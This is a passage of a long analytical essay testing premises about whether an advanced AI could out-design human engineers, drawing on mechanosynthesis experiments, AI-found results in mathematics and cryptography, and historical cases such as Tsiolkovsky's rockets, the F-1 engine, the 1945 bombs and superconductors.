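Researchers could already move atoms when Drexler wrote *Nanosystems*. In 1990 a team at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on nickel at 4 kelvin (four degrees above absolute zero). But the xenon atoms were only weakly held to the surface, and mechanosynthesis requires making and breaking strong bonds. In 2003 a Japanese group did this by using mechanical force to remove and replace single silicon atoms at 78 kelvin. Going further was difficult partly because researchers usually did not know how the atoms at the end of their metal probe were arranged, and the arrangement could change whenever the probe touched something.

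CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has since found a way around this. It descends from Nanofactory Corporation, which was already working on diamond-like nanotechnology in 2008, according to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. Freitas and Merkle have co-written papers with the company. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a microscope that reverses the usual arrangement. The moving probe is a flat silicon crystal, and tall molecules on the opposite surface serve as the sharp tips. Each molecule produces an image of the crystal and can also react with it. The experimenters designed and synthesised the molecules, so they know the structure of their tools.

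In the first demonstration, the researchers lined up a molecule with a chosen hydrogen atom on the silicon, turned off the voltage and brought the two together. If nothing happened, they tried again 50 trillionths of a metre closer. They removed the hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials. Their calculations had indicated that the energy barrier to the transfer, about 1.2 eV at a larger separation, would disappear when the surfaces came close enough. They had also indicated that moving the hydrogen to the molecule would lower the energy by about 2 eV. This wide energy margin helps to explain why the reaction was so reliable.

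Placing carbon was harder. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used a tool in which a germanium atom holds a pair of carbon atoms. On bare silicon, the tool left the carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and it often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. They calculated that the bond between germanium and carbon was only 0.03 eV stronger than the bond between the carbon and the silicon surface. That difference is about 0.7 kcal/mol, which is smaller than the 1 kcal/mol error that chemists allow in an accurate prediction. They say such a small difference made the product hard to predict.

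They then designed a tool for removing silicon. They replaced the germanium with carbon, which made the tool's own bond about 0.30 eV stronger than its bond to the surface, and shortened the legs the molecule stands on. They expected the new tool to keep its carbon and take silicon away, and it did so in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K.

The redesign is a small but clear example of what Drexler recommends. The experimenters could not predict the outcome when the energy difference was smaller than the likely error in the calculation, so they chose a molecule with a difference ten times larger. However, they had already learned a lot from the first tool, so this was not a one-shot design.

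In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) kept the germanium tool but covered the silicon surface with hydrogen. They removed two hydrogen atoms where they wanted the carbon to go, and the tool then placed its carbon correctly in 93% of attempts. They arranged nine pairs of carbon atoms in an X and added new pairs on top of old ones to make chains of four carbon atoms.

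| Operation | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | Blue and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | Cowie and colleagues |
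| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the neighbouring pair as well | 27 of 32 | Cowie and colleagues |

Multiplying the last four rates gives about a 70% chance of completing the eight-atom sequence without a mistake. Even the perfect record for silicon is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2%, which would mean hundreds of errors over tens of thousands of operations. The builders can inspect the site after each step, and in one case Blue and colleagues removed a silicon atom that an earlier operation had left in the wrong place. Larger structures would require this kind of repair routinely.

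Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary from a cryonics publication, concludes that Smalley's two problems turned out to be design problems, at least in these limited systems. Cryonicists have a stake in the answer because they hope for molecular repair, but the conclusion seems right. The experiments also make the scenario in the most worrying row of the common-cause table less likely, because positional chemistry now works for hydrogen, carbon and silicon. They do not show whether the diamond-building reactions that Freitas and Merkle proposed would work, since nobody at CBN placed carbon on diamond.

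About eighteen years passed between the company's early theoretical research and its first carbon structures, which is slow by the standards of the AI debate. A better designer might have needed much less time, and some of the laboratory work is becoming easier to automate. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules.

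### Do the best designs depend on forces that DFT gets wrong?

The point about van der Waals forces, the weak attractions between neighbouring surfaces, comes from a forum sceptic who runs a company trying to develop Drexler's kind of nanotechnology. The sceptic went further and wrote that DFT does not model these forces at all.

This is true of the simplest forms of DFT. They work out the energy at each point from the electron density at or near that point, so they miss the attraction between two clouds of electrons with a gap between them. But chemists have known about the problem for decades, and they usually add a correction. For two atoms a distance r apart, the main term is

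E = −C/r⁶,

where C depends on the kinds of atom, and the correction fades out at short distances, where ordinary DFT already covers part of the effect. Cowie and colleagues used a form of DFT with a correction of this type. For pairs of small molecules, the best corrected methods are typically within a few tenths of a kcal/mol. They are less certain for large ones, because small errors add up over many atoms, and for some complexes of a hundred atoms or more even the most trusted reference methods have disagreed by several kcal/mol.

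The objection also fits *Nanosystems* poorly. Drexler modelled sliding surfaces without DFT, using simpler formulas for the forces between atoms. Chemists had fitted these formulas to measurements, and they include van der Waals attraction. An error in the strength of that attraction would also have little effect on how easily his bearings are predicted to turn. The shaft and sleeve have different numbers of atoms around their circumferences, so as some atoms move into low-energy positions, others move out of them, and the changes in energy nearly cancel.

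Manufacture by mechanosynthesis consists of making and breaking strong covalent bonds, which the CBN researchers found hard to predict. For the carbon placements on hydrogen-covered silicon, Cowie and colleagues calculated bond energies of 5.20 eV between germanium and carbon and 5.14 eV between silicon and carbon. In the experiments the germanium bond nearly always broke, although the energies alone suggest that the silicon bond would break first and the tool would take its carbon away again. A fuller simulation of the pulling motion agrees with the experiments, but the paper offers it as a proposed mechanism, which is weaker evidence than a prediction made beforehand. The sceptic on the forum was right that computed energies can mislead a designer, but attributed most of the problem to the wrong forces.

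### Should small machines be soft?

The physicist Richard Jones makes a broader objection in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. He argues that Drexler's machines are scaled-down versions of large ones, and that nobody knows how well such mechanisms would cope with the strong surface forces and constant thermal motion of the nanoscale. The soft, wet molecular machines in living cells exploit these effects. Their parts drift until they meet, stick together, and change shape as heat shakes them. Jones thinks nanotechnologists would make faster progress by copying them.

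Defenders reply that *Nanosystems* covers thermal motion at length, and Rintamaki agrees that it addresses this criticism rigorously. Defenders add that scanning probe microscopes have positioned their tips with atomic precision at room temperature for decades. *If Anyone Builds It* offers a reason why biology uses soft materials even if stiff ones would perform better. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at best a tenth as strong as the bonds in diamond, so a random mutation often produces a slightly different protein that still works. A tightly bonded structure would give evolution fewer useful variations to select from. If that is right, the absence of diamond machines in nature is weak evidence that they would fail, but the argument does not show that they would work.

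Jones says his worries are particularly serious for devices that have to work in ordinary surroundings. A sealed factory with a vacuum inside avoids most of them. Freitas's artificial blood cell cannot, because its pumps and sensors have to touch blood, which contains thousands of kinds of molecule that might stick to them. The behaviour of the cell's outer surface therefore can't be predicted precisely, even if that of its pressure vessel can.

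Jones has also warned that the surface of a very small diamond sphere tends to rearrange itself into graphite. That is a fair concern for bare diamond, but capping the surface with hydrogen makes it much more stable. Adamantane, a hydrogen-capped cage of ten carbon atoms with the same arrangement as diamond, is stable enough to melt at about 270°C and crystallise again when it cools.

His strongest point may be that many vital components in *Nanosystems* are still "black boxes", for which Drexler specifies a function but not a complete design. An existence argument can hold with some black boxes left in it, since the five-subsystem example needs only a reasonable chance that one of many options would fill each box. But building the machine requires a complete design for every component.

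### Easy to analyse, hard to build

Critics also complain that designs which are easy to analyse tend to be hard to make. Flawless diamond in a vacuum is easy to model because every atom is in a known place, but the need for that precision means no existing factory can make machines out of it. Cells, by contrast, readily make proteins from a DNA sequence, but for most of the history of this debate nobody could reliably predict how a new protein would fold.

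Drexler proposed reaching diamond in stages. His first paper on the subject, in 1981, suggested starting with designed proteins, and *Nanosystems* has chapters on intermediate steps. These steps make the goal more plausible, but they weaken the argument from conservative design, because the designer can choose the final machine for its predictability while the early steps have to use whatever materials people can already shape.

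The complaint is partly justified for particular plans. Before Philip Moriarty joined the diamond project as its experimentalist, he wrote a long critique of Freitas's scheme for making the first diamond tool. The scheme required a growing diamond cluster to form a pyramid, and Jones, discussing the critique on Soft Machines, thought it very probably would not. Moriarty also stressed that researchers need early experiments to show that the principle works, and must then repeatedly revise theory and experiment in light of each other. The CBN results fit that description well. The old tool's 54% success rate on bare silicon led to the new tool in one paper, and the prepared surface in the other paper raised the old tool's rate.

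A partial reply is that a machine can run in very different conditions from those needed to make it. Biostasis points out that chipmakers use vacuum chambers and high temperatures to make chips that work on a desk. So although CBN needs a vacuum and extreme cold, its products may not need them. Someone still has to own and run the equipment.

Rintamaki lists five milestones on the way to Drexler's factories: any mechanosynthesis, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler that can build other machines, and an object large enough to see. By 2026 researchers had clearly reached the first and made a start on the second. The robot arm in *Nanosystems* has about four million atoms, and Freitas's blood cell has 18 billion, a billion times as many as the carbon X that Cowie and colleagues made. A single device working at the million operations per second Drexler calculated could place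 the cell's atoms one at a time in five hours. At one atom a minute it would take about 34,000 years, so building the cell would first require something much closer to Drexler's factory.

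## Whether known physics is already exploited physics

If Drexler's factory is workable, it would use a large and valuable part of known physics that nobody has used yet. A sceptic can reply that nobody has shown it would work. Premise 2, that humans already exploit the regimes they can model reliably, therefore needs testing on less speculative cases.

The clearest early statement of this idea is a comment in the LessWrong discussion of molecular nanotechnology that leplen started in 2013. Another participant had suggested that an AI would have a major advantage in solving hard cases of the Schrödinger equation, since the difficulty of modelling a system depends on who is modelling it. The commenter replied that one could say this of any subject, and proposed the heuristic that the more reliable a field's predictions already are, the less relative advantage we should expect an AI to have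 there. Reliable predictions are a sign that humans with computers are already good at the field, which leaves less room for improvement. Physics is possibly the most reliable science, so the commenter expected an AI's biggest advantages to lie elsewhere, for example in social science, where researchers have to interpret huge, messy data sets.

This is a sensible guess about where an AI would stand out most, but it doesn't settle premise 2. The commenter accepted that an AI might be far ahead in physics because it thought faster or coordinated its copies better, but set this aside because the same would be true in every field. That is fair when comparing fields, but an AI could be weaker at physics than in other fields and still find a great deal that humans have missed. The heuristic also measures people's skill at prediction, when the relevant skill is design. Being able to predict reliably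 how a given bridge will behave is not evidence that people have thought of the best bridge.

In *A conversation with Claude*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) also expects that AI won't get much farther on phenomena humans already mostly understand, because little is left to discover. Smith doubts that new fundamental physics would help inventors, since it would probably matter only at energies nobody can reach, and suggests that the PET scan was the last invention that depended on high-energy physics.

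However, Smith applies this pessimism to the laws of physics, not to everything they permit. Nature may contain patterns too complicated for a person to notice or write down but still stable enough to use, and Smith expects AI to find some of them. Smith is less sure how much they would add to technology, and thinks many may be too fragile to be very useful. AI might only double the power of natural science, Smith thinks, in a loose sense of "double".

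An example from the conversation shows how much people can overlook even when they know the equations. Topological insulators are crystals that insulate on the inside but conduct along their surfaces, and they belong to a wider class of topological materials. Claude, the Anthropic model that Smith was questioning, described a project by Vergniory, Bernevig and collaborators that classified the main database of known inorganic crystals. Roughly 25% to 30% of them turned out to be topological in some sense. Chemists had already made these crystals, and physicists had known the relevant quantum mechanics since the 1920s, but nobody had noticed how common the property was. The discovery has led to few useful devices so far, so it is better evidence that known physics contains unnoticed possibilities than that those possibilities are valuable.

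### Three meanings of "exploited"

When people call a regime of physics exploited, they can mean that physicists know its laws, that manufacturers already make products that rely on them, or that engineers have found nearly all the designs worth having.

Electric motors meet the first two descriptions. Physicists have known the relevant laws since the nineteenth century, and factories make billions of motors. But we can't infer from either fact whether somebody could design a motor with the same power and half the weight. The sceptical argument depends on the claim about designs, because premise 3 is about how much remains to be gained. Sceptics usually argue that the textbooks are complete and that engineers use reliable physics every day, which supports only the claims about laws and products.

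The best evidence that engineers have exhausted a set of designs would be that existing products already approach a physical limit, as some do. A large power transformer loses less than 1% of the energy that passes through it, so no inventor, however intelligent, could make one that delivers 2% more. But this limit applies only to efficiency, and does not rule out a transformer that is lighter, cheaper or quicker to build.

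The number of possible designs is weak evidence that known physics is not yet fully exploited. A machine with 100 parts and ten options for each part has 10^100 versions, and engineers will never try more than a tiny fraction of them. But most of the untried versions could be useless, or barely different from the ones on sale.

### Why few good designs might remain

Nobody can inspect every possible design, so the best defence of premise 2 is indirect. It resembles economists' argument that bargains do not last long in a busy market.

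A predictable design is a fairly safe investment, because an engineer can calculate what it will do and a manufacturer can estimate the profit before spending much. Thousands of companies and many governments employ engineers who have the same handbooks and similar software, and each employer gains by building a design before its rivals do. If a design is valuable, predictable and not too hard to think of, somebody should already have built it. The designs nobody has built should therefore cost more than they are worth, or be too uncertain to attract money. In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter made a similar point about computing, suggesting that many unsolved problems are very hard partly because people with computers have spent decades solving the easy ones.

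A simple model shows how far this goes. Suppose that n engineers look for improvements independently, and that each has a probability p of finding a particular design. The probability that all of them miss it is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np).

Suppose 10,000 engineers each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a particular design. The chance that they all miss it is about 1 in 22,000. If each has only a one-in-a-million chance, they all miss it 99% of the time. A large profession can therefore find nearly all the designs at one level of difficulty but miss nearly all those that are a thousand times harder to find. An AI that was a thousand times more likely per attempt than one engineer to find a given design would do no better than the profession on the harder designs with ten attempts, but would find almost all of them with 10,000.

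The model also overestimates how many designs engineers find, because it assumes they search independently. In practice they take similar courses and usually start from last year's product. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* contains a passage arguing that human science "scales ludicrously poorly" as the number of scientists rises. Its evidence is that there were vastly more scientists in 1970–2010 than in 1930–1970 without a correspondingly larger change, although its author admits to only a distant grasp of most fields. Even if the observation is right, it could support either side. Extra researchers may add little because they repeat each other's work, which would leave many designs unfound, or because good ideas are running out, as we would expect from premise 2.

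### Designs that a market can miss

The market-style defence is most convincing for improvements that are each profitable on their own, such as a better blade for an existing turbine, and much less so for a machine with many new parts that are worthless until all of them exist.

A machine can remain unbuilt even if everyone involved is intelligent and well informed. Suppose it needs 20 new components, each of which costs $50 million to develop and has a 90% chance of working. The whole programme costs $1 billion and has a 12% chance of success, so an investor who has to pay for all 20 components in advance needs a working machine to earn more than $8 billion to break even. A company that develops just one component may never sell it.

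This is roughly Drexler's explanation for the slow progress of his own field. According to a reader's summary in the 2013 discussion, he argues in *Radical Abundance* that the main obstacle to the engineering is how researchers organise it. Scientists can study different parts of nature separately and their findings will still fit together, because nature is a single whole, but pieces of a technology developed that way may not form a useful system. The explanation is plausible, but people whose projects have stalled often blame the organisation of the work, and poor organisation and technical difficulty would look much the same from outside.

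Large initial costs can also deter investors from a predictable design, especially if the returns are distant. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $17 billion in thirty years is worth only about $1 billion today. Companies look for profit, which is different from strategic advantage. Armed forces do look for strategic advantage, but they fund far fewer projects.

A sceptic can fairly answer that an AI would have many of the same difficulties. It would still need the $1 billion, and it would still have to build 20 new components, which is slow and hard to hide. Its chance of success would also be only 12% unless it could predict each component better than human engineers can. Raising its confidence in each from 90% to 99% would raise that chance to 82%. So a market can leave a valuable design unused for reasons that would also stop an AI. The cases most damaging to premise 2 are those in which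 humans failed only because they could not search well enough.

### Fields with complete rules

Mathematics, cryptography and software are good places to look for such cases, because people know all the rules. A proof either follows from its assumptions or does not, and a program's text largely determines what it does. If people tend to exhaust a field once they know its rules, they should have come closest to doing so in the famous problems of mathematics, where the rewards for success are also high.

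AI results in 2026 are strong evidence that they had not. In the conversation with Smith, Claude had said AI was unlikely to make a deep conceptual breakthrough in mathematics autonomously within a couple of decades, and had listed the Navier–Stokes problem among those that probably needed one. AI agents solved it before the end of the year.

The Jacobian conjecture is the easiest case because the answer is so short. It concerns maps that turn one list of n complex numbers into another by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, anyone who knows roughly where a point started can work out its exact starting position from where it ended up. The conjecture was that the rough knowledge is unnecessary, because no two points end up in the same place. Many other kinds of map can send two points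 to the same place even though their determinant is never zero. Seen from above, for example, any short stretch of a spiral staircase covers the floor without overlapping itself, but steps a full turn apart lie over the same spot. Aragon counts 87 years of partial results and failed proofs in *One Tiny Map*.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false (Monash Lens, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*). He had found a counterexample in three dimensions with Anthropic's model Fable 5, after another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, prompted the question. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the counterexample with the proof-checking program Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

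The counterexample consists of three formulas. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, so it has no inverse. A student can check this by hand. Finding the counterexample was much harder, as Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The formulas have degree seven, so the determinant could have had degree 18, and 1,329 of its coefficients had to be zero at once (Tao's post gives the right formula for this number but misprints the result as 1,299). The three formulas together have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 in each. Tao concluded that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find such a map.

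Mathematicians have since used familiar mathematics to explain why it exists. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, any of which could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product. With a suitable restriction on the pairs, the linear polynomial and the quadratic never share a root. After a small change to the cubic, it is then still clear which roots belong to which polynomial, so this multiplication map is reversible near every point. Surprisingly, one three-dimensional slice of these pairs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao could verify this by calculation but had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

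Much of the counterexample is therefore a new arrangement of well-understood parts, in a problem that specialists had studied for decades. They had probably searched less thoroughly than one would expect after 87 years, because a person trying to prove a conjecture is not looking for a counterexample. But a profession that mostly pursues one kind of result is especially likely to leave others unfound. The two-dimensional case is still open.

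The Navier–Stokes result involved a much larger search. These equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. As Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a computer has checked it. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of full-time work if an agent does as much in an hour as a person.

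The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the 88 hours overstate what the agents could find without human direction. Either way, AI made a large contribution. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, which Tao discussed in a post that month. They also relied heavily on AI, and their proof needs no outside force.

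### Codes and software

Neither of those theorems helps anyone build a better machine. Cryptography is closer to practical power, because whoever breaks a widely used code can read other people's secrets. Lattice cryptography is designed to resist quantum computers and relies on the difficulty of certain problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The US standards agency NIST chose the lattice systems ML-KEM and ML-DSA after a public competition in which many capable cryptographers spent years trying to break the candidates.

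On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice problems, with results found by an internal Claude model and proofs checked by machine. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning that it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. For a problem of size 1,024, a typical quasi-polynomial formula gives about 10^30 steps and a typical exponential one about 10^308.

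A number like 10^30 is still far out of reach, and the practical effect has been small. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. NIST said a few days later that it remained confident in its standards. The panel expects the attack to improve, so this could change. The other three papers support the security of some kinds of lattice system, so a better searcher can also help defenders.

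The largest number of discoveries has been in software. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025, and that the security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI. Many of these flaws were in products whose makers had strong reasons to find them first.

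The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so a sceptic can argue that most of the new discoveries have done no visible harm. But the total has doubled, so the number of exploited flaws has also about doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to roughly 1,400 in 2026. Software flaws are also mistakes, so finding a hundred thousand of them shows that people had not inspected their programs well, which is only indirect evidence about how many good designs engineers have missed.

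### Checking without building

The sceptic's best reply to all these results is that nobody had to build anything to check them. A proof checker accepts only correct proofs, so an AI can make millions of bad guesses with little loss and keep the one that works. But a designer of physical objects has to rely on simulations, which have errors.

Searching harder can make those errors more dangerous. If an AI simulates a million designs and picks the one with the highest predicted strength, it will tend to pick one whose strength the simulation overestimates. The table shows the size of this effect under the lognormal model used earlier for safety margins. It gives the strength of the best of a million candidates as a multiple of a typical candidate's strength. The spreads are standard deviations of the logarithm, and the last column assumes the designer applies a safety margin of 4 to the prediction.

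| Real spread among candidates | Spread of simulation error | Predicted strength of the winner | Its likely true strength | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 4.3 | 1.0 | Most of the time |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 7.9 | 2.8 | About 5% |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 4.4 | 4.2 | Almost never |

With an error of 0.3 and a margin of 4, a part not selected for its predicted strength would fail only 0.0002% of the time. Selecting for predicted strength raises the failure rate to about 5% in the middle row, and in the top row none of the apparent improvement is real. A designer can correct for this by lowering the highest predictions, but has to know the size of the errors to do it properly.

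The bottom row applies to premise 2, which is about regimes where the errors are small. There a simulation does nearly the same job as a proof checker, and almost all of the gain that the search finds is real. So the reply supports the sceptic's position much better in imprecise regimes than in reliable ones. In reliable regimes, recent results in mathematics suggest that a better searcher may find a lot, but they don't measure how much its finds would be worth. A bracket four times as strong as the usual one would be useful to an aircraft manufacturer but would not let anyone take over the world, so premise 3 could hold even if human engineers have missed most of the good designs.

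## Inventions calculated before they were built

Inventions that changed a great deal are a better test of premise 3 than a stronger bracket, which nobody expected to be decisive. Historical records show how much of each invention somebody could calculate in advance, what people had to measure or try, and how long it all took.

### Rockets

In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a provincial Russian schoolteacher, published a paper on reaching space by rocket. Drexler regards his work as a masterpiece of exploratory engineering, according to a review of *Radical Abundance* on the website Fourmilab. The paper, which NASA later translated in the *Collected Works of K. E. Tsiolkovskiy* (1954), starts from the conservation of momentum. A rocket gains speed by throwing gas backwards, and each kilogram of gas has more effect as the rocket gets lighter. Adding up these gains produces the rocket equation,

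V = u ln(1 + M₂/M₁),

where V is the final speed, u is the speed of the exhaust relative to the rocket, M₂ is the mass of the fuel (including the oxygen to burn it) and M₁ is the mass of everything else.

To estimate u, Tsiolkovsky assumed that all the heat released when hydrogen burns in oxygen would become motion of the exhaust, which gave 5,700 metres per second. A rocket carrying three times its own mass in fuel would then reach about 7,900 metres per second, nearly enough to orbit the Earth. He also calculated that gravity would reduce the speed of a rocket by a tenth if it climbed vertically with a thrust ten times its weight.

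His figure for exhaust speed was too high. Good hydrogen engines reach about 4,500 metres per second, and kerosene engines reach about 3,000. A rocket also needs a total velocity change of roughly 9,400 metres per second to reach low orbit, including losses to gravity and air resistance. The fuel requirement grows exponentially as exhaust speed falls, so his error affects the fuel estimate more than its size suggests.

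| Exhaust speed (m/s) | Tonnes of fuel per tonne of everything else |
|---|---|
| 5,700 (Tsiolkovsky's figure) | 4.2 |
| 4,500 (hydrogen) | 7.1 |
| 3,000 (kerosene) | 22 |

In the last row, the tanks, engines and payload together can make up only about 4% of the mass at launch, which leaves almost nothing for the payload. Engineers reduce this problem by dropping empty tanks and engines on the way up. Suppose each stage weighs a tenth as much empty as full and has an exhaust speed of 3,000 metres per second. A single stage could not exceed 6,900 metres per second even if it carried nothing. But with two stages, each weighing eight times as much when full as whatever it carries, the payload reaches about 9,700 metres per second and makes up 1/81 of the launch mass.

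Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper describes a single rocket, although Fourmilab credits him with showing by that year that a multistage rocket could reach orbit. He set out the idea of stages in 1929, in a work on "rocket trains" whose spent cars fall back to Earth. The 1903 paper also repeated a report that iron becomes dozens of times stronger in liquid air. After a German critic challenged this in 1927, Tsiolkovsky replied that he had only repeated what he had read, and that it was enough if the engine did not melt.

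Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper used an exhaust speed about a quarter too high, included no stages and made a false claim about iron, but its conclusion was still right. An argument that something is possible can be right despite mistakes like these, because later engineers have time to correct them. A rocket built directly from the paper would have failed. Tsiolkovsky knew he was far from a working design, and wrote that the problem needed "a thousand times more work" than he had done.

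### What engine builders learned by failure

Some of that work was still unfinished more than fifty years later, when American engineers began testing the F-1, which would power the first stage of the Saturn V moon rocket. They chose the shape of its combustion chamber and nozzle with high confidence in how it would perform, but they could not predict whether the engine would burn steadily. Pressure waves in the burning gas of a large engine can reinforce themselves until they wreck the engine, a problem called combustion instability. The program's manager recalled in NASA's *Solving Combustion Instability and Saving America’s First Trips to the Moon* that an unstable F-1 would burn through its chamber in milliseconds.

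The trouble was mainly in the injector, the plate that sprays fuel and oxygen into the chamber. The first designs were based on an engine with less than a third of the thrust. In 20 of the first 44 full-scale tests, the pressure began to swing by more than its average value. Oefelein and Yang (1993), in *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines*, count about 3,200 full-scale tests during development. Around 2,000 of them were part of a four-year emergency program, at a rate of about ten a week. The engineers tried fourteen basic spray patterns and fifteen arrangements of baffles, the metal dividers that split the injector's face into compartments. To check a design, they set off a small explosive charge inside the running engine and watched whether the disturbance died away.

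In the end, according to NASA, 65 of the engines flew on 13 rockets without any instability. But a generation later, theory still could not replace testing. In 1993, Oefelein and Yang considered the records of full-scale tests the largest and most reliable source of information for designing better engines.

The Soviet Union's moon rocket, the N1, shows what can happen without such tests. Its designers used thirty smaller engines in the first stage and never fired the complete stage on the ground. All four launches failed between 1969 and 1972. Rocket builders still learn from explosions. SpaceX's Starship reached orbit for the first time in September 2026, then came back early and blew up (Live Science's *SpaceX's Starship reaches orbit for the first time, then returns early*). In November the company caught a returning Starship in the arms of its launch pad, but the booster had exploded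 shortly after liftoff (PBS News' *SpaceX’s Starship returns from orbit and is captured by launch pad arms* (2026)). SpaceX chooses to fly early and accept some failures, so its explosions make rockets look less predictable than they would be for a more cautious builder.

Premise 2 was false for rocketry in 1903. Anyone with a chemistry handbook could have shown that known physics allowed spaceflight, but nobody exploited this for decades. The gain was also very large, since the same technology produced satellites and intercontinental missiles. However, the 54 years between the paper and the first satellite are a poor measure of how long the experiments had to take, because for much of that time hardly anyone was paid to work on rockets. After the German army began to fund rockets seriously in the 1930s, its engineers took only about ten years to fly a V-2 successfully.

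### Two bombs in 1945

The two atomic bomb designs of 1945 are unusually easy to compare because the same laboratory produced both. Its scientists judged the uranium bomb predictable enough to use without a full test, and they had only enough uranium for one. The first uranium bomb ever exploded was the one dropped on Hiroshima. They did not trust the more complicated plutonium bomb until they had tried it, so they exploded one in New Mexico three weeks before Hiroshima. Some of the physicists bet on how much energy the test would release. Their guesses ranged from nothing to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT, and early estimates of the result were around 20,000 tons.

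The uranium bomb is probably the best historical example of conservative design producing something transformative. It wasted nearly all of its very expensive material, and it still destroyed a city. It is therefore a serious counterexample to the idea that a designer who gives up performance for predictability must also give up the advantage. (How decisive the resulting American monopoly was is a separate matter, which a later section discusses.)

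But the scientists could make that prediction only because they had spent years measuring. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and physicists then had to find out how the relevant materials behaved. The wartime project cost about $2 billion and employed well over 100,000 people at its peak, most of them building and running the factories that produced the material. The laboratory had planned to use a simple design for plutonium too, but tests in 1944 on plutonium from a reactor revealed a property that would have stopped the design from working. Nobody could have confidently deduced this property from the earlier samples, which had not shown it. The laboratory had to reorganise around the other design.

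The bomb also fits premise 2 better than the rocket does, because fission was a new regime and people built a weapon from it within seven years of discovering it. This suggests that a designer looking for large, predictable gains should concentrate on physics that has been measured recently but not yet used. An AI that read the whole scientific literature might be good at finding such physics, but it would depend on other people's experiments to discover it, and to build the bomb it would also have needed the factories.

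### Superconductors

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a critical temperature. Physicists have a good theory of conventional superconductors, in which vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs, but not of the copper oxides known as cuprates. This makes superconductivity a useful test of whether the best materials are ones whose properties physicists can predict.

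A standard formula for the critical temperature of a conventional superconductor is

T_c = (ω/1.20) exp[−1.04(1 + λ) / (λ − μ(1 + 0.62λ))],

where ω is an average vibration frequency expressed as a temperature, λ measures how strongly the vibrations affect the electrons, and μ, usually about 0.1, accounts for the electrons' repulsion. Light atoms vibrate faster, so theorists looked for high critical temperatures in compounds rich in hydrogen, the lightest element.

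In 2014 theorists calculated that a compound of hydrogen and sulphur would superconduct at roughly 190 to 200 kelvin (K) under a pressure of 200 gigapascals (GPa), or about two million atmospheres. A year later experimenters reported superconductivity at 203 K, at a somewhat lower pressure. In 2017 two groups predicted that lanthanum hydride would superconduct at about 275 to 290 K, and within two years experimenters had measured 250 to 260 K. The top of that range is about 13°C below the freezing point of water. But the sample has to stay under about 190 GPa, which *Physicists Just Set a New World Record For Superconductors* (Irving, 2026) compares with the pressure in the Earth's outer core, so it can't be used to wire a city.

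At ordinary pressure the predictable class does much worse.

| Material | Class | Critical temperature | Pressure | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium diboride | Conventional | 39 K | Ordinary | Measured in 2001 |
| Lanthanum hydride | Conventional | Up to 260 K | 190 GPa | Predicted, then made |
| Mercury cuprate | Cuprate | 133 K | Ordinary | Trial, 1993 |
| The same, compressed | Cuprate | 164 K | 31 GPa | Trial, 1994 |
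| The same, after compression and sudden release | Cuprate | 151 K | Ordinary | Trial, 2026 |
| Lithium gold hydride | Conventional | 91–116 K | Ordinary | Calculated, never made |

Experimenters found the cuprate superconductors in 1986 by testing oxides that most physicists considered unpromising, and theorists still disagree about why they work. *Researchers closing the gaps on high-temperature superconductors* (McRae, October 2026) reports evidence that an electronic state found in these materials may compete with superconductivity rather than foster it.

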